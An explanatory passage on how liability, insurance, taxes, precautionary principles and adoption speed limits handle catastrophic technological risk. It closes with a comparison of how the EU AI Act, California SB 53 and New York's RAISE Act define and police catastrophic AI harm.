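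States that compete for military or economic advantage face the same problem. Suppose two rivals are developing the same technology. A state that skips a precaution gains an advantage worth $6 billion a year at the expense of a careful rival. It also adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster, which would hurt both equally. The table shows the average yearly result for one state, compared with its result if both are careful.

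| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **This state takes the precaution** | 0 | −$10.5 billion |
| **This state skips it** | +$1.5 billion | −$9 billion |

Each state is $1.5 billion better off if it skips the precaution, whatever its rival does. But if both skip it, each loses $9 billion a year.

States have more reason than firms to be careful, because they bear much more of the harm themselves. In this example, both states would be careful without any agreement if the advantage were worth less than $4.5 billion. Two firms worth $50 billion each would skip the precaution for anything above $450 million. A large country may therefore find it worthwhile to act alone, as the United States would have with CFCs.

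A government can impose the same rule on competing firms, but no authority can do that to competing states. International courts generally cannot hear a claim against a state that has not accepted their jurisdiction. After the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe in 1986, the Soviet Union paid other countries nothing, and none of them took it to court. States therefore need treaties that penalize those that stay outside, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade restrictions.

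### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear pool

Governments could require firms to insure against harm they cannot pay for. In the trillion-dollar example, an insurer that broke even would charge $10 billion a year for full cover without the precaution and $1 billion with it. Taking the precaution would therefore save the firm $9 billion a year in premiums, which equals the precaution's value to society. No firm would buy this insurance voluntarily, because 95% of the premium would cover losses the firm could leave to the victims.

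Shavell found that compulsory insurance improves safety only if insurers can see how careful a firm is. Insurers can more easily check whether a nuclear plant has a particular safety device than how well it trains its operators. If the premium doesn't depend on training, an insured company has less reason to train its operators well than an uninsured one, which would be risking its own money. Economists call this loss of caution *moral hazard*, and it is apparently why the Soviet Union banned liability insurance.

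A trillion dollars is also more than insurers can promise to pay. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, had roughly $700 billion of capital at the end of 2024 to cover every kind of disaster.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks a well-designed insurance requirement could still make AI developers safer. Insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to satisfy formal checks without becoming safer. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, to cover only the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer.

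American nuclear power already has a scheme of this kind, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owners of each plant buy $500 million of private insurance for the site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every reactor in the country have to contribute up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at

$500 million + (95 × $158 million) ≈ $15.5 billion.

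A 5% surcharge on the contributions can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. After that, the owners owe nothing more, and under Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance, Congress decides whether victims need further help. According to the Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the cap on liability helped encourage private investment in nuclear power. It did so partly by leaving the public with the risk of the largest accidents.

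The nuclear pool gives every owner a reason to care how the others run their reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own organisation to inspect plants. But the federal government also licenses and inspects every reactor, so the industry's safety record is weak evidence of what the pool would achieve alone. The pool is also small compared with the cost of a severe accident. Japan's government estimates that the 2011 Fukushima disaster will cost more than ¥23 trillion, or about $160 billion, including compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant.

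Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar scheme for AI. Developers would have to carry insurance and would be liable for certain catastrophes even if they had not been negligent, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves. Even a cap far below the possible harm can give firms some reason to take precautions. The $1 billion precaution would save the firm $1.8 billion a year if it had $200 billion of insured liability and its insurer could see that it had taken the precaution.

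### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to make AI developers pay for catastrophic risk while those companies still exist. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that revealed a danger of catastrophe, its developer would pay punitive damages, which are added to compensation, to reflect that danger.

Suppose that small accidents happen 1,000 times as often as a $1 trillion catastrophe with the same cause. For each small accident, the firm would pay extra damages of a thousandth of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. With a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, it would have about ten small accidents a year and pay $10 billion in extra damages, which would give it a strong reason to fix the cause. But if only ten small accidents happened for each catastrophe, the extra damages would have to be $100 billion per accident, twice what the firm is worth.

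Weil acknowledges that this approach deters only disasters that would follow smaller, more likely incidents. No such incidents preceded the damage from CFCs, and there might be none before a disaster caused by a mirror bacterium. Firms might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore base the damages largely on how closely the risk of small accidents tracks the risk of catastrophe, although a jury would find that hard to judge.

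The idea would require changes to US law. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* says that the law now requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such damages might be unconstitutional and would give developers only a vague signal about what to fix. It proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer according to its risk.

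### Taxes on risk

A government could also tax the risk. Shavell's 2005 survey, also called *Liability for Accidents*, gives the example of a firm with $100,000 whose pollution has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. The firm could not pay for the harm, but it could pay a tax of $10,000, which is the expected harm. In the trillion-dollar example, the tax would be $10 billion a year without the precaution and $1 billion with it. Because the firm pays before any harm occurs, the tax works even for disasters that would leave no courts.

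The rate would be hard to set. A tax on carbon dioxide is relatively simple, because governments can measure the fuel that people burn and each tonne does similar damage. Nobody can measure the yearly chance that a laboratory or an AI company will cause a catastrophe. If the true risk is 0.1% and officials think it is 1%, the tax will be ten times too high. Specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of an engineered pandemic differed by a factor of nearly four. To reward precautions, officials would also have to know which ones work, in which case they could simply require them.

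### Why regulators still need lawsuits

Regulators also lack information, which is Shavell's main reason for combining regulation with liability. In his model, the harm a firm could cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only how the figures are spread across firms and has to set one standard for all of them. The best standard makes each firm spend about $86 on care, which is too much for the safest firms and too little for the most dangerous.

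Liability can correct some of this. If firms have $80,000 each and victims sue 90% of the time, most firms will take more care than a low standard requires. The regulator can then cut the standard to $70, which affects only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If firms have $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the threat of a lawsuit won't make any firm exceed the standard, so the best standard is again $86.

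A firm that could pay for only 5% of the harm it might cause has an even weaker incentive to prevent it, so Shavell's model favours relying on regulation for planet-wide harm. Lawsuits, such as those against AI companies in 2026, can still deter smaller harms that the same firms could pay for. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues for a larger role for liability because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. He was responding to an article by Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Shavell's model supports their view for the largest harms and Weil's for the rest.

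Companies that meet a regulatory standard can usually still be liable for harm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013) that meeting the standard should sometimes protect them completely from liability, because courts make mistakes and unpredictable judgments discourage useful activity. This protection is easier to justify for a mature industry, where officials know what good practice looks like. The developer of a new technology may know of a danger that the rules do not cover, and if following the rules ended its liability, it would have less financial reason to address that danger.

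## How irreversible and uncertain losses change the decision to regulate

Regulators usually value a precaution by multiplying the size of a loss by how much the precaution reduces its probability. This works well for losses that people can recover from, because good and bad years average out. For example, an insurer that covers a million houses pays for roughly the same number of fires every year. But no good years would follow the end of civilization to make up for the loss. Nobody knows the probability of such a loss for many new technologies, and by the time a regulator learns it, the technology may have spread too far to withdraw.

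### Repeated ruin

Like any other 1% yearly risk, a 1% yearly chance that a technology destroys civilization adds up to about 63% over a century, which leaves a 37% chance of survival. An average can hide this. Suppose that the world economy grows by 3% a year without the technology and by 5% with it. After a century, a world that avoided the technology is about 19 times richer. A world that used it is about 131 times richer if it survives and has nothing if it does not, for an average of

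0.37 × 131 ≈ 48 times.

The risky technology looks more than twice as good on average, even though it will probably kill everyone. The average doesn't account for the fact that most people would value survival far more than an increase from 19 to 131 times today's wealth.

Small risks add up across technologies. If a hundred technologies each carry a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of ruin, the total is about 1% a year, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own risk is tiny.

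Civilization can last indefinitely despite facing a risk of ruin every year, if that risk falls fast enough. If the risk started at 1% and shrank by a tenth every year, the total chance of ruin would be about 10%. A dangerous period can therefore be worth going through if it leads to lasting safety, which is why faster growth lowers total risk in some economic models.

### How much the largest disasters matter

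The average loss can depend heavily on disasters that nobody has ever seen. The table compares two imaginary worlds where a disaster that kills 100,000 people has a one-in-10 chance of happening each year. In one world, a disaster ten times as large is ten times as rare, and in the other it is a hundred times as rare.

| Deaths in the disaster | Yearly chance if ten times as rare | Average deaths a year | Yearly chance if a hundred times as rare | Average deaths a year |
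|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Both worlds have a *fat tail*, which means that the probability of extreme events falls slowly as their size increases. Human height has a thin tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. In the world where larger disasters are a hundred times as rare, an analyst can ignore the biggest ones and still estimate the total expected deaths almost correctly. In the other world, leaving out any row removes a fifth of the expected deaths.

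The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance itself makes the tails of a probability distribution fatter, meaning that extreme outcomes become more likely. People who have seen a limited number of outcomes can estimate the typical one fairly well, but they are less sure how widely outcomes vary. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, which has thin tails. The chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the average is about one in 3.5 million. If there is a 1% chance that the true standard deviation is twice as large, the chance of a result that extreme rises to about one in 16,000, more than 200 times as high. More data reduce this effect but never remove it, because extreme events are too rare to measure.

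Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, combined this with the fact that people value an extra dollar more when they are poorer. In his model, as disasters get worse, the value of an extra dollar to the survivors grows faster than the probability of the disaster shrinks, so the expected benefit of keeping something in reserve for the worst cases has no upper limit. He called this result the *dismal theorem*.

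To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to assume a value for civilization. Call it *λ*, so that society would give up 1% of its consumption to avoid a chance of 1% / *λ* that civilization ends. If the chance of the end is *q*, then under his main assumptions the share of consumption that society would give up to remove it is

*qλ* / (1 + *qλ*).

The share of its consumption that society would give up depends on *λ*, and regulators cannot determine by experiment which value to use. For *q* = 0.5%, society would give up 83% if *λ* = 1,000 and 33% if *λ* = 100, which is roughly how people value their own lives.

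Weitzman's main example was climate change. Averaging 22 studies, he estimated a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by more than 7°C, and by even more if thawing soils released their methane. He called these numbers extremely crude, and they are now out of date. Research can reduce the estimated chance of an extreme outcome without ruling it out. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that a doubling would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, although that range leaves out some of the slow releases that worried Weitzman.

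### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, accepted that extreme events can matter a great deal but thought the dismal theorem needed very strong assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the example of an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions about how people value consumption, we would have to pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰. In practice, societies tolerate some tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

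A fat tail produces an unlimited expected loss only if it is fat enough relative to how quickly an extra dollar gains value as people get poorer. Weitzman usually assumed that halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. Nordhaus studied 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that output fell by more than half in 1.1% of overlapping ten-year periods, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. With a tail like this, the theorem would hold only if halving consumption made an extra dollar worth at least 16 times as much. These data are good evidence about national disasters but weaker evidence about global ones, because each of those countries could still trade with a world that had not collapsed.

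Nordhaus offers a test that regulators can use without settling the theory. Suppose a building code keeps houses 100 metres from a fault line to protect them from the worst earthquake in a century. Regulators could repeat the calculation for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, then in 10,000. If the safe distance stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the decision depends on events they know almost nothing about. Nordhaus adds that an extreme event affects the choice only if some policy can prevent it.

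Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the critique, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He pointed out that Nordhaus's own climate models used the same assumptions about the value of consumption. The models also estimated the damage from extreme warming by extending a curve fitted to mild warming, and an equally plausible curve would justify much deeper cuts in emissions. Weitzman is right that an analyst who leaves out the worst cases must defend that choice, although Nordhaus is also right that the theorem cannot show how much to spend.

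### A precautionary principle for ruin alone

The *precautionary principle* is the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which most governments signed, contains a mild version, in which uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, propose a much stricter version for far fewer cases. If an action might cause irreversible ruin that spreads worldwide, they would require its supporters to show with near certainty that it is safe. For local harms, they would weigh costs and benefits as usual.

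Some advocates of precaution argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. They also argue that when one possible outcome is ruin, greater uncertainty is a reason for more caution. If climate models are unreliable, for example, warming could be much worse than they predict as well as much milder, yet people who distrust the models often conclude that governments should do less.

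Genetically modified crops show how much the principle depends on which dangers count as ruin. Taleb and colleagues would severely limit these crops because they can breed with wild plants and spread uncontrollably. They would allow small amounts of nuclear power, since its accidents are terrible but local. Weitzman judged the crops far less worrying than climate change. He reasoned that nature has already tried countless combinations of genes, and that plants designed for farming are unlikely to outcompete wild ones. Taleb and colleagues answer that a natural mutation starts in one place and usually dies out there, while a company can plant an engineered one on several continents within a few years. Farmers have grown such crops since the 1990s without an ecological disaster, which is evidence against a large yearly risk but not a very small one.

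The weakest part of the argument is treating ruin as infinitely bad. Almost any action could conceivably lead to ruin, so taken literally, the argument would forbid almost everything. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as zero in practice, such as those from natural variations of a kind that life on Earth has survived trillions of times. But regulators must then judge which new risks are close enough to zero, which is the question they began with. The principle is still useful for mirror bacteria, because they could spread worldwide and going without them would harm almost nobody. It is less useful for AI, where the possible benefits are large and people disagree about whether ruin is likely.

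### When every option is dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects that the precautionary principle, taken seriously, "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates dangers of its own. For example, a ban on a new medicine protects patients from side effects but leaves them with the disease.

A government that rejects nuclear power as a precaution and burns coal instead can make people less safe. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson cites an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 people in 2010. Forecasts put the eventual deaths from the Chernobyl accident at about 4,000. By these figures, the United States could have replaced its coal plants with nuclear reactors, suffered three accidents as deadly as Chernobyl every year, and still saved lives.

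Taleb and colleagues' principle does not apply to this example because they do not count a reactor accident as ruin. The principle is harder to apply when both options could lead to ruin. Cooling the planet with reflective particles released from aircraft risks rapid warming if the flights stop, but without the particles, extreme warming might also be ruinous. If the loss is infinite for both options, multiplying it by the probabilities cannot show which is better, so a government would have to compare the probabilities themselves.

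Sunstein's own proposal is narrower. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends special precautions against worst cases when an outcome could be catastrophic. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians tend to delay when the costs come now and the benefits come long after they leave office. A danger with unknown probability may also call for more caution than one with a known probability. These are reasons to correct a bias towards doing too little. Unlike treating a catastrophe as infinitely costly, they still allow a government to decide that a precaution costs too much.

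For irreversible harm, Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, suggests that regulators think of delay as buying an option, which is the right to decide later with better information. Suppose that a technology has a 90% chance of being safe and worth $100 billion, and a 10% chance of doing $500 billion of damage that nobody can undo. If a regulator approves it now, the average result is

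(0.9 × $100 billion) − (0.1 × $500 billion) = $40 billion.

If a one-year study would show whether the technology is safe, and the delay would cost $5 billion in lost benefits, the regulator could wait and approve only a safe technology:

0.9 × $95 billion = $85.5 billion.

The option to wait is therefore worth $45.5 billion. If the regulator could instead withdraw a dangerous technology after only $20 billion of damage, immediate approval would be worth $88 billion, and waiting would be a mistake.

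Few harms are fully reversible or fully irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A more useful question for regulators is how long a repair would take and what it would cost. Technicians can reinstall software in days, the ozone layer takes decades to recover, and nobody can bring back an extinct species.

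### Errors in the risk estimate

All these calculations need a probability, which may itself be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let *F* be the chance that the safety argument contains a serious flaw. Then

chance of disaster = (1 − *F*) × (chance if the argument is sound) + *F* × (chance if it is flawed).

Suppose that scientists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total is

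(0.999 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This is about a thousand times the scientists' figure. For a disaster that would kill all 8.2 billion people, expected deaths rise from about 8 to about 8,200. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the original calculation would hardly change the total. The correction matters much less for larger risks. A calculated risk of 10% would stay at about 10%.

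Serious mistakes are common enough to make these numbers realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

In 1942, physicists on the American bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the energy released would cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. Early calculations reassured them enough to test a bomb in July 1945. A year later, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a report. They found that at every temperature, hot air would lose more energy as radiation than fusion would add, even under assumptions that exaggerated the fusion, so the reaction would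 die out. They still recommended more work, because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Hundreds of later nuclear explosions in the atmosphere did not ignite it.

The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test in the Marshall Islands, calculated a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. Neutrons turn lithium-6, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel, into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the designers had allowed for this. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium and release another neutron, so the lithium-7 supplied a great deal of extra fuel. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Ord and colleagues point out that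 the underlying physics was adequate, but the designers had left out a reaction.

Two cases are too few to show how often such calculations fail. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that energy losses always exceeded energy gains, so they could exaggerate the danger wherever they lacked data. The designers of Castle Bravo, however, needed an accurate prediction, and any omission could make it wrong. A regulator can trust a safety argument more if it still holds when every uncertain number is assumed to be unfavorable.

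Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, physicists put the yearly chance that it would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion. They argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature without destroying planets or stars. The argument took about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would mean a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because anybody who makes such a calculation must live on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion.

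The flaw in the collider's safety argument supports Ord and colleagues' point about how easily experts miss mistakes. But the collider turned out to be even safer than originally estimated, which highlights the weakest number in their formula, the chance of disaster when a safety argument is flawed. That chance may be far below one in 1,000, because most activities are harmless whether or not anyone has proved it. Nobody knows how far below, and Ord and colleagues think anyone who assumes a very low figure should have to justify it.

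Extremely small risk estimates deserve particular suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had analysed the risk of dangerous black holes at a larger European collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. The published analysis was more convincing because it gave three arguments. Black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars would still show that black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. Three independent arguments that each have a 1% chance of being wrong would all fail only one time in a million. Real arguments usually share some assumptions, so regulators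 should ask for reviews by teams that use different methods.

### Too early to know, too late to act

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that regulators who wait for better evidence are often unable to act once they have it. While a technology is new, governments can change it fairly easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist controls. This is known as *Collingridge's dilemma*.

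Parson finds that the dilemma is much less severe for some technologies than for others. Regulators can recognise some harms early even when the technology is new. A new engine may burn fuel in an unfamiliar way, but chemists already know what its exhaust gases do to lungs. Regulators can also keep control of a technology at a late stage if the danger is concentrated in a few places. A nuclear power station has several backup systems because its designers knew they could not predict every failure.

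The dilemma is most severe when a technology causes harm in a way nobody has seen before, as CFCs did when they destroyed ozone. It is also severe for general-purpose technologies such as AI and gene editing, because the danger depends on how people later use them. Parson notes that companies were already selling simple gene-editing kits to hobbyists for about $200, which makes later control very difficult.

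The timing of the evidence does not always determine how governments respond. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades despite an early warning, while governments phased out CFCs even though they were already in use worldwide.

Parson suggests that governments intervene earlier, sometimes at the research stage, but make the rules easy to tighten or loosen as evidence arrives. This would shift power from elected legislatures to technical agencies. It would also require agencies to give up powers they no longer need, but regulation too can become entrenched, because the officials and companies that have adapted to a rule may want to keep it.

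### Learning by waiting or by using

How quickly a society should adopt a risky technology depends partly on how it learns about the risk. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models this decision. In the model, a new technology makes any industry that adopts it more productive but may also make a disaster possible, and nobody knows at first whether it does. After a disaster, some industries may be unable to go back to the old technology. The longer people go without bad news, the more confident they become that the technology is safe.

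A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 10% chance of revealing itself each year. After ten years without bad news, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to

(0.5 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 26%.

After twenty years it is about 11%. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, and typically faster as confidence grows. But if the damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, they find that society should adopt the technology more slowly the faster it improves. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt it too quickly. Applying the same rule to every industry helps but generally doesn't fully correct this.

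The economist Joshua Gans replied in 2025 that people often discover a technology's harms by using it. If so, they learn little by waiting, and adopting sooner, finding the problems and fixing them is generally better. He considers this argument stronger if people can later abandon the technology. In the example of the $100 billion technology, waiting was worthwhile only because the study revealed the danger. If the regulator learned nothing during the year, approving the technology afterwards would be worth $35.5 billion instead of $40 billion.

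Gans's argument fits harms that are frequent, visible and limited, such as a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. It is much weaker for planet-wide harm. Chemists found the danger of CFCs by calculation, after decades of use had failed to reveal it. With a mirror bacterium, the first release might cause the disaster. A small trial can combine the advantages of both approaches, but only if the harm stays small yet large enough to notice.

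### Speed limits and risk ceilings

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how widely to use a technology and can never reduce that level. The company may know more about the danger than the regulator, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. The best rule is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the level of use that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology, given what it knows.

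The company may move more slowly than the cap allows. In the model this never leaves society worse off, because a company that is keener than society to expand would hold back only if it had reason to worry. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it stands to gain. They also show that, among rules with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator will never want to replace partway through.

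Even with the proof, the cap is hard to choose. The regulator must know how much society would gain from a safe technology and lose from a dangerous one at every level of use, and must start with the right odds that the technology is dangerous. It must also be able to measure the level of use and punish violations severely enough to stop them. The model has only one company, so no rival can overtake it. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that the rule still works if slower expansion also gives people time to develop protection. Anthropic gave a similar reason for a delay it announced in November 2026.

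Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, accounts for a possible rival by limiting the delay. In Gan's model, a regulator makes two promises about AI development. A *risk ceiling* limits the chance of catastrophe in any month, and a *development deadline* limits how many months late each advance may arrive. Gan asks whether a company can keep both when nobody knows how much safety research reduces the risk.

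The numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to beating the top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A rival might catch up after a year of delay, so the company has 18 + 12 = 30 months. Without protection, the monthly risk from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve it

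log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8 times.

In the scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months if the company spends all its computing power on safety, so the research takes about 17 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and the company could not keep both promises.

Safety research and AI development must both fit within the 30 months, but growth in computing power makes this easier. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. A company that spent the first year on safety could then follow its original development schedule, one year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for further safety research. At the lowest productivity for which this plan keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

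The total risk can be high even with a monthly ceiling. A 1% chance each month adds up to about 26% over 30 months, just as a 1% yearly risk becomes dangerous over a century. The plan's total risk is lower because it keeps the monthly risk below the ceiling most of the time.

Safety work also needs money and computing power that could be used for other things. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the company takes computing power from its customers early on and keeps developing AI at full speed. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. Slowing development sacrifices less for extra safety than taking computing power from customers does if customers could not make much use of the computing power that becomes available when development ends.

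The results of both of Gan's models depend most on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. A regulator who committed today to a risk ceiling and a deadline would be guessing whether any company could meet both.

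## How current AI rules define and police catastrophic harm

No regulator can yet measure how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe, so lawmakers have based their rules on quantities they can measure. California and New York define catastrophic harm by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage. The two states and the European Union decide which models to cover mainly by how much computation went into training them. Their rules mainly target *frontier AI models*, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at a given time.

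### Three laws

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Systemic risk means a danger specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they could harm health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The European Commission, which enforces the rules, counts loss of control over a model as a systemic risk.

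A model belongs in this category if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models, according to the part of the Act's preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*. Capability is hard to measure, so under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume it for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). A developer can contest this by showing that the model is less capable than presumed, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission can also add a model trained with less computation.

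California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies.

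New York adopted the same definition in its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and again in amended form in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The earlier version set the harm threshold at 100 people (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amendment lowered the threshold but also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

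| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Same as California |
| **Models** | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
| **Companies with the fullest duties** | Any that offers such a model in the EU | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
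| **Main duties** | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety plan, report on each new model and report critical incidents | Same as California, plus registration |
| **Time to report an incident** | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
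| **Status in December 2026** | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of the three laws requires a government to approve a model before its release. New York's comes closest. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to register and pay their share of the regulator's costs before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. But registration covers names, addresses and owners, not the safety of the model, and a company that fails to register faces a fine of only $1,000 a day.

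The fines differ much more than the duties. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to $1.5 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of that revenue, which is too little to deter a company that would save a billion dollars by skipping a precaution. The state laws therefore depend mostly on publicity. California also protects safety employees who warn the authorities about a danger.

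In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter version of the same law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

### Why the harm threshold is so low

Fifty deaths is about the toll of a small airliner crash. Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation is the death of 15% of humanity, so it is higher by a factor of

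1.2 billion / 50 ≈ 25 million.

His economic threshold is a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, or about $60 trillion a year at today's output. California's $1 billion threshold is one sixty-thousandth of a single year's loss, so an incident could easily exceed the state thresholds without causing planet-wide harm.

One reason to set a low threshold is that the same failure can do very different amounts of damage. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the death toll depends on how well the pathogen spreads, which the developer may not know. A rule that applied only when hundreds of millions of deaths were foreseeable would be almost impossible to enforce, because no prosecutor could show that a particular model was likely to cause that many.

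California mostly asks companies to publish documents and report incidents. A much smaller danger can justify these duties than would justify the drastic policing Bostrom had in mind. The state's legislators wrote that prompt reports would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged.

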